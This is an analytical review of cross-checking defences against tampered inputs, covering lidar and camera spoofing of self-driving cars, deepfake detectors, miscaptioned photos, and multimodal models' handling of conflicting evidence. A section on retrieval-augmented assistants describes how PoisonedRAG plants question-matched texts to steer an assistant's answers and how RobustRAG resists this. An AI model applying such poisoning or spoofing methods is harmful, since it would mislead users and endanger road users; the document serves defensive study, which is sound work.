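A system with one sensor can still check whether its latest reading follows from earlier ones. For example, a car does not normally appear suddenly eight metres ahead. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses an existing network that predicts, from 20 earlier lidar scans, what should occupy each cell of a map seen from above. The check flags a detected object if the network predicted something else in most of the cells the object covers.

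Researchers added a fake object about 8 metres ahead of the car in each of 362 recorded scans. PointPillars, a widely used program that detects objects in lidar data, accepted 353 of the fake cars, and the check flagged 348 of those. PointPillars also accepted 325 fake pedestrians, but the check flagged only 185 of them, or 57%.

The high figure for cyclists, 324 of 341, is probably misleading. The prediction network gave the right label to only about 1% of the cells occupied by real cyclists nearby. A check that flags any object whose predicted label doesn't match would therefore flag nearly all real cyclists too.

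Each fake object in this experiment appeared in only one scan. A false car that first appeared far away and then approached would have a history, and the researchers left that case for later work. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks in *SoK*, judge that existing techniques can maintain a false lidar object over many frames. Real objects can also lack a history, as when a child steps out from behind a parked van, so a vehicle cannot safely ignore everything that fails the check.

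Later methods apply the same idea to camera images. PhyScout, a 2024 framework, looks for inconsistencies in space and time to detect spoofing of self-driving cars. *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, by Xu, Deng and Zhang, extends this approach to other robots. Their software finds corners and edges in each image, uses the robot's estimate of its own motion to predict where those points should be in the next image, and measures the average error.

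If someone falsifies the motion estimate, the predicted points land in the wrong places. In one simulated attack, the error rose to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40. If an object is hidden or mislabelled instead, the points on it still move as predicted, and the method uses this to detect the tampering. When the researchers changed a vehicle's label from "car" to "bird", the unchanged motion indicated that only the label had changed.

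Xu and colleagues report that the method detected 99.5% of attacks in clear conditions, within a tenth of a second. Neither it nor the two rival methods they tested detected any attacks in fog, so an attacker could wait for fog. The method also raised false alarms at highway speeds, where the camera had fewer stable points to follow. Without a rate for those false alarms, we cannot calculate how likely an alarm is to indicate a real attack. The simulated attacks on position and motion ended within ten frames, so we cannot tell from them whether the method would catch a spoofer who gradually shifts the position over several minutes.

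### Three scanners instead of one

Adding more copies of the same sensor can also help, though not necessarily by revealing a disagreement between them. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues simulated a car with one, two or three lidars in a virtual model of Tokyo's Shinjuku district. Across 3,115 scenes, they attacked only the central lidar. One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points to between one and three metres behind it. The other deleted every point in a sector up to 40 degrees wide.

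At full strength, the first attack hid vehicles 75% less often when the car had two lidars than when it had one, and 83% less often when it had three. For the second attack, the reductions were 65% and 83%. The paper also reports that under the first attack, cars with two or three lidars still found over 99% of vehicles, compared with about 30% for cars with one. That improvement is much larger than 83%, so the paper must have counted detections differently for the two measures. The pedestrian results are not informative because the detector could hardly find pedestrians even without an attack.

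The driving software merged the scans into one before looking for objects and never compared them. The untouched lidars supplied the points that the attacker had moved or deleted, so the vehicle stayed visible, but nobody learned of the attack. In this arrangement, a third lidar serves more as a backup than as a way to detect tampering.

Merging would not protect the car from a fake object in the same way, because the false points would remain in the merged scan. But the other lidars would record real points behind the supposed object, as if their light had passed through it. Hallyburton and colleagues describe an existing defence, CARLO, that looks for this sign within a single scan. A system with several lidars could look for it by comparing their scans, which would let it detect the attack as well as survive it.

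### Forging the lidar to match the camera

All of these checks assume that the attacker leaves some inconsistency. Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2021 how an attacker who can tamper only with the lidar can avoid a conflict with the camera. A camera image shows an object's direction but does not directly measure its distance. If the camera detects a car, the car could be anywhere inside a frustum, a region shaped like a pyramid with its tip cut off, which widens away from the lens. False lidar points anywhere in that region match the camera's detection of the real car, so software that matches camera boxes with lidar boxes detects no conflict.

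This attack exploits the gap that the more-than-2q rule describes. Two scenes that differ only in a car's distance can produce the same box in the image, so only one of the vehicle's two sensors, the lidar, can tell them apart. To withstand one falsified sensor, the vehicle would need at least three sensors that can do this.

The researchers tested the frustum attack on eight detection systems, three that used only lidar and five that also used a camera, in more than 75 million simulated attacks. All eight were vulnerable, including those that had resisted cruder forgeries. The attacker needed to know roughly where a real vehicle was, but needed no knowledge of the detection software. The researchers also sustained the attack over successive frames, long enough to mislead the software that tracks moving objects.

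In later tests, Hallyburton and colleagues included a version of the attack that moves a real vehicle's lidar points closer or farther along the line of sight. With ordinary fusion, it created a false danger in 60% of KITTI scenes and 57% of nuScenes scenes. The disagreement monitor reduced these rates only to 35% and 41%, because the camera still detected a car in that direction.

Comparing separate tracks removed nearly all of the false objects, because that design also estimates distance from the camera image. A car 20 metres away appears half as tall as the same car at 10 metres. If the camera software places it at 20 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a lidar reading of 10 metres is clearly inconsistent. The estimate depends on an assumption about the size of cars, just as the slant of Knill's disks depended on the assumption that they were round. It is reliable enough for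 ordinary traffic but might be wrong for a large toy car. The system still lost track of the real vehicle in some of these attacks, because it could detect the conflict but not resolve it.

### One object, two sensors

In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed physical objects with shapes and textures meant to mislead the recognition software of both the camera and the lidar. Both sensors measure the object accurately, so the attacker doesn't have to fake a signal, but both programs fail to recognise it as an obstacle. The two channels agree because the same object misleads both, just as one careless rinse caused the two angle-of-attack sensors to freeze.

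Comparing scans over time does not help much either. You et al. acknowledge that their check would miss an object that sits on the road as the car approaches, because it is consistent from one scan to the next. The attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the vehicle's recognition models or very similar ones, which Hallyburton et al. say is necessary to design such an object. They also say it is unclear whether an object designed for one set of models would work on others.

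### Did the matching phantoms fool fusion?

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested the most direct form of coordinated tampering, which places a fake object in the camera image and a matching one in the lidar data. They added a fake car to 200 KITTI scenes and a fake pedestrian to another 200, each between 20 and 40 metres ahead. The detector accepted 342 of the 400 fake objects (176 cars and 166 pedestrians). A fake object counted as accepted if the detector gave it the right label at about the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

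The researchers conclude that false agreement between sensors can defeat fusion. Their experiment does not establish this, because the detector, PointPillars, may not have used the camera at all. Hallyburton and colleagues list PointPillars as a lidar-only system. Khan and colleagues, whose team includes both researchers from the phantom paper, write in their survey that detectors of this kind use only lidar data, but later call PointPillars a fusion model.

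The phantom paper describes a fusion step that attaches camera features to each lidar point before detection. A standard PointPillars network has no inputs for such features, so someone would have to modify and retrain it. But the paper says the model was pre-trained and describes no retraining. In one figure, the paper attributes the detection of a phantom pedestrian to the injected lidar points.

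A control experiment could show whether the detector used both sensors, but the paper reports only the combined attack, with no trials of the fake lidar points alone, the fake picture alone, or the two in different places. A detector that used both sensors should accept far fewer phantoms when the picture showed an empty road, while one that ignored the camera would accept about 342 whatever the picture showed.

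The earlier experiment by You and colleagues, which changed only lidar data, suggests what the missing control might show. PointPillars accepted 98% of the fake cars and 90% of the fake pedestrians. Khan and Hasan's figures were 88% and 83%. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different datasets and You and colleagues placed their objects much closer. Still, the 2026 result could have occurred even if the fake picture had no effect.

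Khan and Hasan's broader claim is probably true anyway, because it follows from the same reasoning as the power-grid proof and doesn't depend on their results from 400 scenes. An experiment could show how closely the forgeries have to match and whether anyone can produce them outside a computer. Khan and Hasan inserted both phantoms digitally and left the physical attack to future work.

### What a consistent forgery costs

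Cross-checks work best against an attacker who can reach one sensor and ignores the others. That probably describes many opportunistic attackers, which is a good reason to have the checks. Other attackers have to keep the channels consistent with each other, and how hard that is varies a lot.

A patient satellite spoofer who shifts the robot's apparent position by 10 centimetres a second needs 200 seconds to move it 20 metres, and has to keep the transmitter within range of the moving robot throughout. Signals that carry proof of their origin would make this even harder. An attacker who uses the frustum needs a real vehicle in the right direction and has to follow it. The designer of a deceptive object needs good copies of the recognition software, but the finished object needs no power, timing or aim.

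Forging signals to two sensors at once from the roadside seems to be the hardest attack. The signals have to match in time as well as place. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, which is enough to separate a phantom pedestrian's image from its lidar points. Khan and colleagues list further difficulties, including sunlight, the infrared filters in car cameras and the risk of overloading the sensor, and do not claim that the complete attack is physically feasible in all conditions. Of the 48 studies in their survey, only 15 included any real-world testing.

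Even a forgery that deceives the detector may not affect the driving. Zhang and colleagues stress that an error has to persist through fusion, tracking and planning before it causes harm, and that creating false objects within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. But they also point out an easier way to make a car brake. If a false vehicle at medium range appears to be moving towards the car, the prediction software can project its path into a collision, so the attacker doesn't need to create a false object close by.

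An attacker who is already inside the vehicle's software avoids most of these difficulties. Xu and colleagues simulated their attacks by redirecting data between parts of the Apollo system, without lasers or transmitters. Someone with that kind of access to both the camera and lidar data would not have to worry about sunlight or aim, and could insert matching phantoms with a script, as Khan and Hasan did, with only a little more programming than faking one sensor's data would take.

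## Can cross-checks expose fabricated video, audio and documents?

Like an attacker inside a car's software, someone who forges a video can rewrite all the data, both picture and sound. But many forgers change only one, or change both and match them imperfectly. A common kind of deepfake replaces a real person's speech and redraws the lips to fit. Detectors look for moments when the lips still don't match the sound.

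### Learning how lips and sound normally fit

The obvious test is whether the mouth opens when a word begins. However, many genuine videos fail it, because recording and encoding errors often shift the whole soundtrack by a few frames. Feng, Chen and Owens (2023), in *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection*, instead trained a detector to learn how the timing behaves in real videos, without showing it any fakes. It works in three steps:

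1. One network compares each moment of the picture with the sound up to 15 frames earlier or later, and estimates how probable each of the 31 possible delays is.
2. A second network predicts each frame's estimates from those of the frames before it, over two seconds of video (50 frames).
3. The detector adds up the prediction errors. A high total means that the timing is unlike that of real footage.

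Suppose the sound in a genuine clip lags by three frames throughout. The delays are 3, 3, 3 and so on, which is easy to predict. In a fake, they might run 0, 4, −2, 5. If the second network gives the correct delay a probability of 0.8 in each frame of the genuine clip, the error is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, per frame and 11 over the whole clip. If it gives the correct delay a probability of only 0.2 in the fake, the total is about 80. (The best version of the detector predicts all 31 probabilities instead of a single delay, but the principle is the same.)

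On FakeAVCeleb, a widely used collection of deepfakes, the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.945 across four kinds of fake video. A simpler version that judged each frame's delay separately, and so noticed mainly large misalignments, reached 0.86. Although trained on English speech, the detector scored 0.869 on 200 Korean clips. It did worse on fakes that paired real video with a fake voice, scoring 0.716. Feng and colleagues also warn that it is poorly suited to forgeries that change a speaker's appearance but not the motion of the mouth. In such a face swap, the lips still match the sound.

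### Detectors that learned something else

Most detectors learn from clips labelled real or fake, so they can use any difference between the two groups, including accidental ones. *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) found that fake clips in popular datasets often began with a brief silence that the real ones lacked. Detecting that silence alone gave an AUROC above 0.98. When the researchers trimmed it, one detector designed to find mismatches between picture and sound fell from 0.992 to 0.549, barely better than chance.

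*DeepFake Doctor* (Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach, 2025) reports that the silence occurs in every kind of FakeAVCeleb forgery that includes a fake voice. It also identifies a flaw in how detectors are usually tested on new kinds of forgery. The usual test holds one kind back during training, but several of the kinds use the same lip-redrawing program, Wav2Lip, so holding back one of them still leaves Wav2Lip fakes in the training data. Feng and colleagues used this test for the rival detectors in their comparison. This may have inflated the rivals' scores, but not those of their own detector, which was trained without any fakes.

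A second accidental clue, reported in November 2026, is file size. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, used each file's size divided by its length as a suspicion score, without analysing the picture or sound. The score reached an AUROC of 0.91 on a dataset of more than a million videos and 0.86 on FakeAVCeleb, but it was no better than guessing on a third dataset. Nobody yet knows what causes the size difference, or whether it leaves traces in the picture and sound that an ordinary detector could pick up.

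Simple classifiers that learned the file-size pattern on one of the first two datasets also worked on the other. Researchers often test a detector on a second dataset to check that it hasn't just memorised the quirks of the first, but this fails if both have the same quirk.

A high score therefore doesn't show that a detector compares its two channels, just as the phantom-car experiment didn't show that the car's detector used its camera. A better test uses real video and a real voice that don't belong together. Zong, Lin and colleagues made such clips for *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) by pairing video of a person speaking with a different recording of the same person. Apart from traces of the editing, the only thing wrong with these clips was that the lips didn't match the sound.

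Their detector, which compares the mouth with the sound moment by moment, caught 96% of these clips. A basic moment-by-moment version caught about 94%, but a version that summarised the mouth movements and the speech over the whole clip before comparing them caught only about 7%. Summarising discarded most of the evidence of a conflict, much as the visual system does when it fuses two depth cues.

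### Newer fakes and unfamiliar generators

Zong and colleagues also tested clips in which Wav2Lip had redrawn the mouth to fit the new speech. Ten human volunteers recognised only 35% to 37% of these as fake, compared with about 87% of the clips with swapped sound. The detector caught about 94%, but it had been trained on Wav2Lip fakes. It caught only 83% of fakes made with Video-Retalking, a program it had not been trained on.

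An older synchronisation checker, SyncNet, caught 80% of the unfamiliar fakes, almost as many as the new detector, but it also rejected 74% of the genuine videos. The new detector rejected only 3 out of 320. It was therefore about 88 times as likely to flag a fake video as a genuine one, while SyncNet was only 1.1 times as likely, which made SyncNet's alarms almost worthless. Even so, if one video in a thousand were fake, only about 8% of the videos the new detector flagged would be fake.

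Synchronisation checkers have particular trouble with programs like Wav2Lip. Wav2Lip's developers used a synchronisation checker to train it, so it learned to draw lips that such a checker would accept.

Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) ran the broadest recent test, *BabelFake*. They recorded 496 consenting people speaking five languages and made about 380,000 fake clips with 11 video programs (8 of them from 2025 or 2026) and 4 voice-cloning programs. Detectors can do well on these fakes after training on them, but no detector trained on other data exceeded an AUROC of 0.80 overall.

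The best of these, SpeechForensics, checks whether lips and sound stay consistent over time. Its score depended heavily on the forgery. It scored 0.97 on fakes that one program made with a cloned voice, but only 0.44, worse than chance, on clips in which another program, KeySync, had redrawn the mouth to fit a real recording. It scored 0.67 when KeySync used a cloned voice instead.

Most of the detectors were less accurate when the sound was real. Detectors that compare lips with sound may find fewer mismatches when the voice is real, but this can't be the whole explanation, because detectors that ignored the sound often did worse too. Segna and colleagues suspect that a cloned voice also makes the picture worse. People were also fooled more often when the sound was real. They accepted 63% of KeySync's clips with real sound as genuine, compared with 38% of those with a cloned voice, though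 the 63% figure comes from only 30 videos.

After discovering the silence problem, Smeu and colleagues proposed AVH-Align, a detector trained only on real videos, which therefore can't learn accidental features of fakes. Its AUROC on BabelFake was 0.185. Given one real clip and one fake, it rated the real one as more likely to be fake over 80% of the time. Reversing its scores would have produced an AUROC of 0.815, higher than that of any detector in the test.

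Segna and colleagues suggest that its training dataset may be to blame, because the fakes in that dataset alter only part of each clip. That explanation doesn't fit this version of AVH-Align very well, since it was trained only on the real clips. Lip-sync software may produce neater timing than a home webcam does, making the fakes look more consistent than the genuine recordings. If so, a checker that treats any mismatch as suspicious will flag genuine recordings. Changing it to treat a perfect match as suspicious would make it miss cruder forgeries.

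### When one generator makes both picture and sound

Until recently, most video generators produced silent clips, and a separate program added the sound afterwards. According to *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), systems such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 generate picture and sound together, with matching lip movements and sound effects. In a common design, one network builds the picture and another builds the sound, and each repeatedly uses information from the other's unfinished output. *OmniVAE* (2026) also aligns the compressed codes from which both networks start.

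A generator that produces video and audio together coordinates the tampering by design. When a forger dubs a real video, a detector can compare the false sound with the real lip movements. In a jointly generated clip, neither channel records a real event, so a mismatch is only a flaw in the generator, and developers are working to remove such flaws.

Video generators still produced mismatches between sound and picture in 2026. *BRITE* (2026) tested them on implausible scenes. Sora 2 scored 0.55 for synchronisation and Veo 3.1 scored 0.63, while both scored above 0.9 for showing the right subject. The generators often made suitable sounds but matched them only loosely to the timing of the picture. However, implausible scenes are a hard case, and a forger would more often want a plausible one, such as a person talking at a desk.

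Sound can still reveal that a video is generated. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) tested AI models on videos of quiet, close-up sounds, which require precise timing. It shows one clip from Sora 2 and one from Veo 3.1 that a model recognised as generated when given picture and sound, but accepted as real when given only the picture. These two examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often sound helps.

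In *MVAD*, Hu, Diao and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors work on clips with generated picture and sound. They trained detectors on clips from Sora 2 and tested them on clips from three other generators (Kling 3.0, Vidu Q2 and Seedance 2.0), a test on which random guessing would be right half the time.

| Detector | What it compares | Accuracy on unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|
| LipFD | Lip movements and sound, with head pose | 66% |
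| AVFF | Learned features of picture and sound | 45% |
| AVH-Align | Learned features of picture and sound | 32% |

These figures are rough, because some other averages in the paper's tables are impossible given the numbers they summarise. The test also put detectors that look for lips at a disadvantage, because the dataset includes clips of animals, objects and scenery, some with no lips to check. *AVFakeBench* (2025) tested 11 general-purpose AI models that accept both video and sound, which might suit such clips better, and found that they had trouble judging whether the two channels match.

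If the same generator produced both picture and sound, the best evidence of fabrication will probably come from another source, such as a bystander's video of the same event or a signed record of the file's origin.

### Real pictures with false captions

A forger can mislead with a genuine, unaltered picture, for example by using a photograph of last year's flood to illustrate a false report of a flood yesterday. Researchers call this out-of-context misinformation.

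Comparing a photograph with its caption often won't reveal a false date or place, because the photograph doesn't show either. A picture of a flooded street, for example, could come from any of thousands of floods.

COSMOS, which Shivangi Aneja and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares two captions that different sources have attached to the same picture. It first learns which part of a picture a caption describes, by training on pictures paired with their own captions and with random ones. If both captions describe the same part but have different meanings, it flags the picture as out of context. It was right in about 85% of the researchers' test cases. But the method needs a second caption and doesn't determine which of the two is false. It could also flag two true captions, such as one that describes a woman as a lawyer and another that describes her as a marathon runner.

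NewsCLIPpings, a dataset that Grace Luo and colleagues published in the same year, tests the more direct comparison. Its pictures and captions come from four news outlets, including the BBC and *The Guardian*. A program makes false pairs by replacing the original picture with a similar one from an unrelated story. *E-FreeM2* (2025) describes the usual test set as 7,264 pairs, balanced between true and false.

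The first detectors, which used only the picture and its caption, were right about 60% of the time. In 2022, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues raised this to about 85% by searching the web for other pages that used the picture and other pictures that matched the caption. By 2024, a system called SNIFFER had reached about 88%. Most of the improvement came from adding channels rather than examining the picture and caption more closely. The search would find much less for a picture that has never appeared online.

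High scores on this task may also be misleading. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025) cites evidence that models often exploit quirks of the datasets instead of determining whether a caption is true. *NepOOC-M* (2026) reports that in some settings the text alone is enough to find the answer. It found the same problem in its own Nepali and English benchmark and attributed it largely to how the benchmark was built. The VERITE dataset includes controls meant to stop models from succeeding with only one channel. Detectors also tend to do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of news, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*.

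Text can mislead a model even when the picture contains the answer. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about pictures, accompanied by persuasive text that contradicted the pictures. Performance dropped by an average of 48.2%.

### Documents that contradict one another

Many AI assistants search for relevant documents before answering a question and add the text to the language model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a delivery company's assistant has to find out whether Elm Street is open. It retrieves ten pages, some listing the street as open and others as closed.

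An ordinary language model processes the pages together and writes one answer, which resembles early fusion in a car. It has no separate step for weighing the pages by reliability or testing whether they conflict. Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models readily accept a coherent text that contradicts what they learned in training, but tend to favour a text that supports what they learned if the prompt contains both. In 2024, Alexander Wan and colleagues found that models give a lot of weight to how closely a page matches the question and largely ignore signs of quality that people care about, such as scientific references. Also in 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues reported that models tend to favour whichever claim appears most often.

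An attacker can easily produce pages that match the question and repeat one claim, as Wei Zou and colleagues showed in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Each planted text has two parts. The first makes the search tool select the text, and in the simplest version it is a copy of the question. The second is a passage, written by a language model, that supports the attacker's answer. When the researchers planted five of these for each question in a collection of millions of texts, the system gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

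Five planted texts are a tiny fraction of the collection, but the search tool in the main experiments passed only five texts to the model. The planted texts could therefore supply all of its evidence, with no genuine text left to contradict them. Retrieving more texts reduced the attack's success but did not stop it.

### Answering from each text separately

Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence called RobustRAG in 2024. The model answers the question several times, each time using only one retrieved text or a small group of them, and a program then combines the answers, which makes this a form of late fusion. In one version, the program counts the important words in all the answers, discards any that appear too rarely, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. A planted text can still corrupt the answer based on it, but it can't change how the model reads the texts used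 for the other answers, for example by including a statement that they are out of date.

Suppose three of the ten pages about Elm Street are planted and say "closed", while the other seven say "open". If a word needs at least four votes, "closed" fails and "open" passes, whatever the attacker writes in the planted pages. For questions like this, the researchers can prove a minimum quality for the answer as long as fewer than a stated number of texts are planted.

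As with sensors, this protection requires the genuine texts that answer the question to outnumber the false ones. If only three of the seven genuine pages mention Elm Street and the model declines to answer from the other four, the vote is three to three and neither word passes. If all the retrieved pages are planted, the vote is unanimous for the wrong answer.

Late fusion also loses evidence that is useful only in combination. One page may say that the Harvest Fair closes Elm Street, and another that the Harvest Fair is today. Neither page alone shows that the street is closed today, so a model that reads them separately may miss this.

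Votes also work badly when a question has more than one right answer. A question about "Michael Jordan" might concern the basketball player or the computer scientist, and a majority vote would discard the answer about whichever man had fewer pages. In 2025, Han Wang and colleagues built a test called RAMDocs that mixes such ambiguity with false and irrelevant documents. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave exactly the right set of answers only 32.6% of the time. In the researchers' method, separate copies of a model each answer from one document, then debate their answers over several rounds. It beat earlier methods by up to 11 percentage points on one other dataset and up to 16 on another.

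### Five copies of one source

Suppose an independent page about Elm Street is right 90% of the time. It would list the street as closed with probability 0.9 if the street were closed and 0.1 if it were open, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Five independent pages that listed the street as closed would multiply the odds of closure by 9⁵, or 59,049. If four of them had copied the fifth, all five together would multiply the odds by only 9.

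Now add two independent pages that say "open", and assume that the street was equally likely to be open or closed beforehand.

| What the five "closed" pages really are | Odds of closed to open | Probability that the street is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 9⁵ / 9² = 729 | 99.9% |
| One honest report and four copies | 9 / 9² = 1/9 | 10% |
| Five pages by someone who would say "closed" in any case | 1 / 9² = 1/81 | 1% |

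The assistant would see the same seven pages in every row, with the same five-to-two majority, so neither a vote nor a test that only measures how much the pages disagree can distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, the assistant would need to know where the pages came from.

Deleting identical pages would remove exact copies but miss reworded ones. News sites often rewrite the same agency report, and the planted texts in *PoisonedRAG* differ in wording because a language model writes each one separately. Counting publishers instead of pages would help, just as counting gateways instead of instruments helps at an oil well, but an attacker could respond by publishing the five pages on five different websites.

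## Do AI models notice when their own inputs conflict?

When an assistant processes seven web pages about Elm Street together, no separate program compares them, so the model has to catch any conflict. The same is true of models that accept pictures, sound and text at once. Suppose the delivery company gives such a model the doorstep photograph and the customer's message, and asks whether the parcel arrived. The model could follow one source, blend the two, or point out that they disagree. In experiments published in 2026, models seldom pointed out a disagreement unless someone asked about it, and they often failed to do so even when asked.

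### Which source wins

Earlier studies often concluded that models rely more on text than on pictures. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites several of these studies and reports that models correct a false count in the question less often as the number of objects in the picture grows.

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested whether the reliability weighting found in human perception could explain these preferences. They gave four small models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. In their example, the picture shows a blue sky and the passage calls the sky grey. They blurred the pictures and replaced random words in the passages to varying degrees. The models shifted gradually towards whichever source was still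 clear, much as people rely more on touch when what they see gets noisier.

The researchers measured how strongly each source supported its answer by showing it to the model alone. They then predicted the model's preference when it had both:

log odds of the text's answer = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

Here π₀ is the model's preference before it gets any evidence, e_T and e_V are the changes in log odds that the text and the picture each produce alone, and β_T and β_V are fixed weights. Suppose π₀ is zero, the passage alone makes "grey" 20 times as probable as "blue", and the picture alone makes "blue" 7.4 times as probable as "grey". Then e_T is 3 and e_V is −2. If both weights are 1, the log odds are 1 and "grey" has a probability of 73%. If the text's weight is only 0.65, the two answers are almost equally probable.

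The researchers fitted the weights to cases with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict the models' preferences in new cases where both sources could be degraded. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variance in preferences for three models and 69% for the fourth. A rule that always followed the more convincing source did much worse.

Models often followed the text over the picture because the text was stronger evidence. A model can read the answer directly in a passage but has to interpret a picture. On one set of questions about real-world scenes, the text's evidence was 2.88 times as strong as the picture's for the model Qwen3.5. The model gave text only about two-thirds of the weight it gave pictures, but the text still contributed almost twice as much.

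A 73% preference for "grey" could come from two strong sources that conflict, or from one weak source and a blank picture. The number alone doesn't distinguish these cases, just as the robot's merged position doesn't show how far apart its two readings were. The main test also gave a model no way to report the conflict, because the researchers scored only the two competing answers.

Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models answer freely in *Tri-PvP*. Each of their 8,000 test cases combined an image, a recording and a sentence, each supporting a different answer, such as a different animal. The answers matched the image most often in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test condition, and the recording usually had the least influence. In most combinations, fewer than 10% of the answers mentioned the conflict or listed all three possibilities without choosing one.

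Models did this more often when all the evidence was verbal, with a written sentence in the image and a spoken one in the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 60% of its answers in these cases, but the other four models ranged from 1.5% to 13.6%.

No fixed ranking of sources explains all these results. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) found that most models reacted more to damaged text than to damaged images in arithmetic problems, but more to damaged images when a chart conflicted with a written report. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) reports that the order in which a model receives the sources can also affect how much it appears to rely on text.

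### False claims about a film

A model might fail to report a conflict because it never detected it, or because it detected the conflict but didn't act on it. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures in *Senses Wide Shut*. They collected 500 film clips of one to five minutes and wrote four questions about each. Every question takes a premise for granted and asks about something else.

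In one clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt while a woman stands in a doorway. One question mentions the maroon shirt and asks for the colour of the woman's dress. A second question is identical except that it calls the shirt blue. The other two questions form a similar pair in which a sound detail is changed, for example from a delicate string melody to a loud drumbeat. Each question has four ordinary answers and two further options, one for reporting that a visual detail in the question is wrong and one for reporting that an audio detail is wrong.

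The researchers tested eight open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives results for six of the nine, first for questions about the picture, then for questions about the sound.

| Model | Correct answers when the premise was true | False premises rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% / 71.4% | 6.6% / 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% / 69.0% | 16.0% / 0.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6% / 54.2% | 9.0% / 6.6% |
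| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% / 66.6% | 16.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% / 46.6% | 72.8% / 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% / 53.8% | 94.0% / 48.6% |

Seven of the open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual premises and 6.6% of the false audio ones. Four never rejected a false audio premise, partly because the rejection options always came last. When the researchers shuffled the options, Video-SALMONN-2's rejection rate rose from 0% to about 16%. The audio premises also tended to be vaguer (about a style of music, for example), which may have made them harder to check and contributed to the gap between the visual and audio results.

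Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected many more false premises, but they also rejected true ones, so they got fewer ordinary questions right. If every mistake Gemini made on true visual premises was a false rejection, it was only 1.9 times as likely to reject a false premise as a true one. The real ratio is probably higher, because some of those mistakes must have been ordinary wrong answers.

Changing the instructions sometimes helped. When warned that the premise might be wrong, Qwen2.5-Omni rejected 40.8% of false visual premises, up from 16.0%, and its accuracy on true ones fell by only 6 points. It rejected about as many false audio premises as before. More often, new instructions made a model reject more premises, whether true or false. When asked to say whether each description was true and briefly explain why, OmniVinci rejected 86.8% of the false visual premises but accepted only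 22.4% of the true ones. Across all the questions in this format, the eight open models judged 51% to 55% of premises correctly, while guessing would give 50%.

A model can also do badly when asked only whether two channels match. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of one model whether a video's sound and picture belonged together, and all three scored close to chance. Aligning the two channels better in time changed the model's bias towards one answer but did not make it more accurate.

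### What a probe can find

As a model processes its input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In one of the eight open models the list has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, here the probability that the premise is false. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled questions, then test it on questions about other films. The model itself doesn't change. (Researchers have also trained probes to find measurement tampering.)

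The probes in Nguyen and colleagues' study detected false visual premises with up to 86% accuracy, excluding one model whose near-perfect score the researchers considered uninformative. The test contained two true premises for every false one, so a probe that labelled every premise true would have scored 67%. With equal numbers of each, the probes scored 79% to 83%, still far better than the models' own answers.

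However, the wording of the questions partly revealed the answer, because a language model had written the false details and its choices left a pattern. A simple classifier that saw only the words of each question was right 73.4% of the time for visual premises and 71.4% for audio ones. A probe could get much of its accuracy from the same pattern, because the hidden states also contain information about the question.

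To correct for this, the researchers removed the parts of the hidden states that best predicted a numerical summary of the question's text, then trained new probes on what was left. These scored 77% to 81% for visual premises, only 3 to 7 points above the word-based classifier, and 65% to 70% for audio premises, which is below it. Clues in the wording may still have inflated the visual scores. A classifier that used the numerical summary alone scored only 66.8%, so the summary must have missed some of these clues, and removing it may have left them in place.

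The evidence that these models encode a conflict with the picture is therefore moderate, and the evidence for sound is weak. The probes also don't show that a model has identified which detail is wrong. They may partly respond to premises that are generally implausible.

### Feeding the signal back

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the signal. They trained a small network to estimate from the hidden state whether the premise was false, and used its estimate to raise the scores of the two rejection options. Across the eight open models, the average rejection rate for false premises rose from about 11% to 54%, while average accuracy on true ones fell from about 65% to 52%.

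Switching a random fifth of all answers to a rejection would have lowered accuracy on true premises by the same amount, but would have raised the rejection of false ones only to about 29%, even if the model always chose the right one of the two rejection options. So the signal does help to separate true premises from false ones, but it may not have come from the film. For seven of the eight models, the small network was right 70% to 72% of the time, about as often as the classifier that used only the words. Feeding that classifier's output into the models instead would show how much the film contributed.

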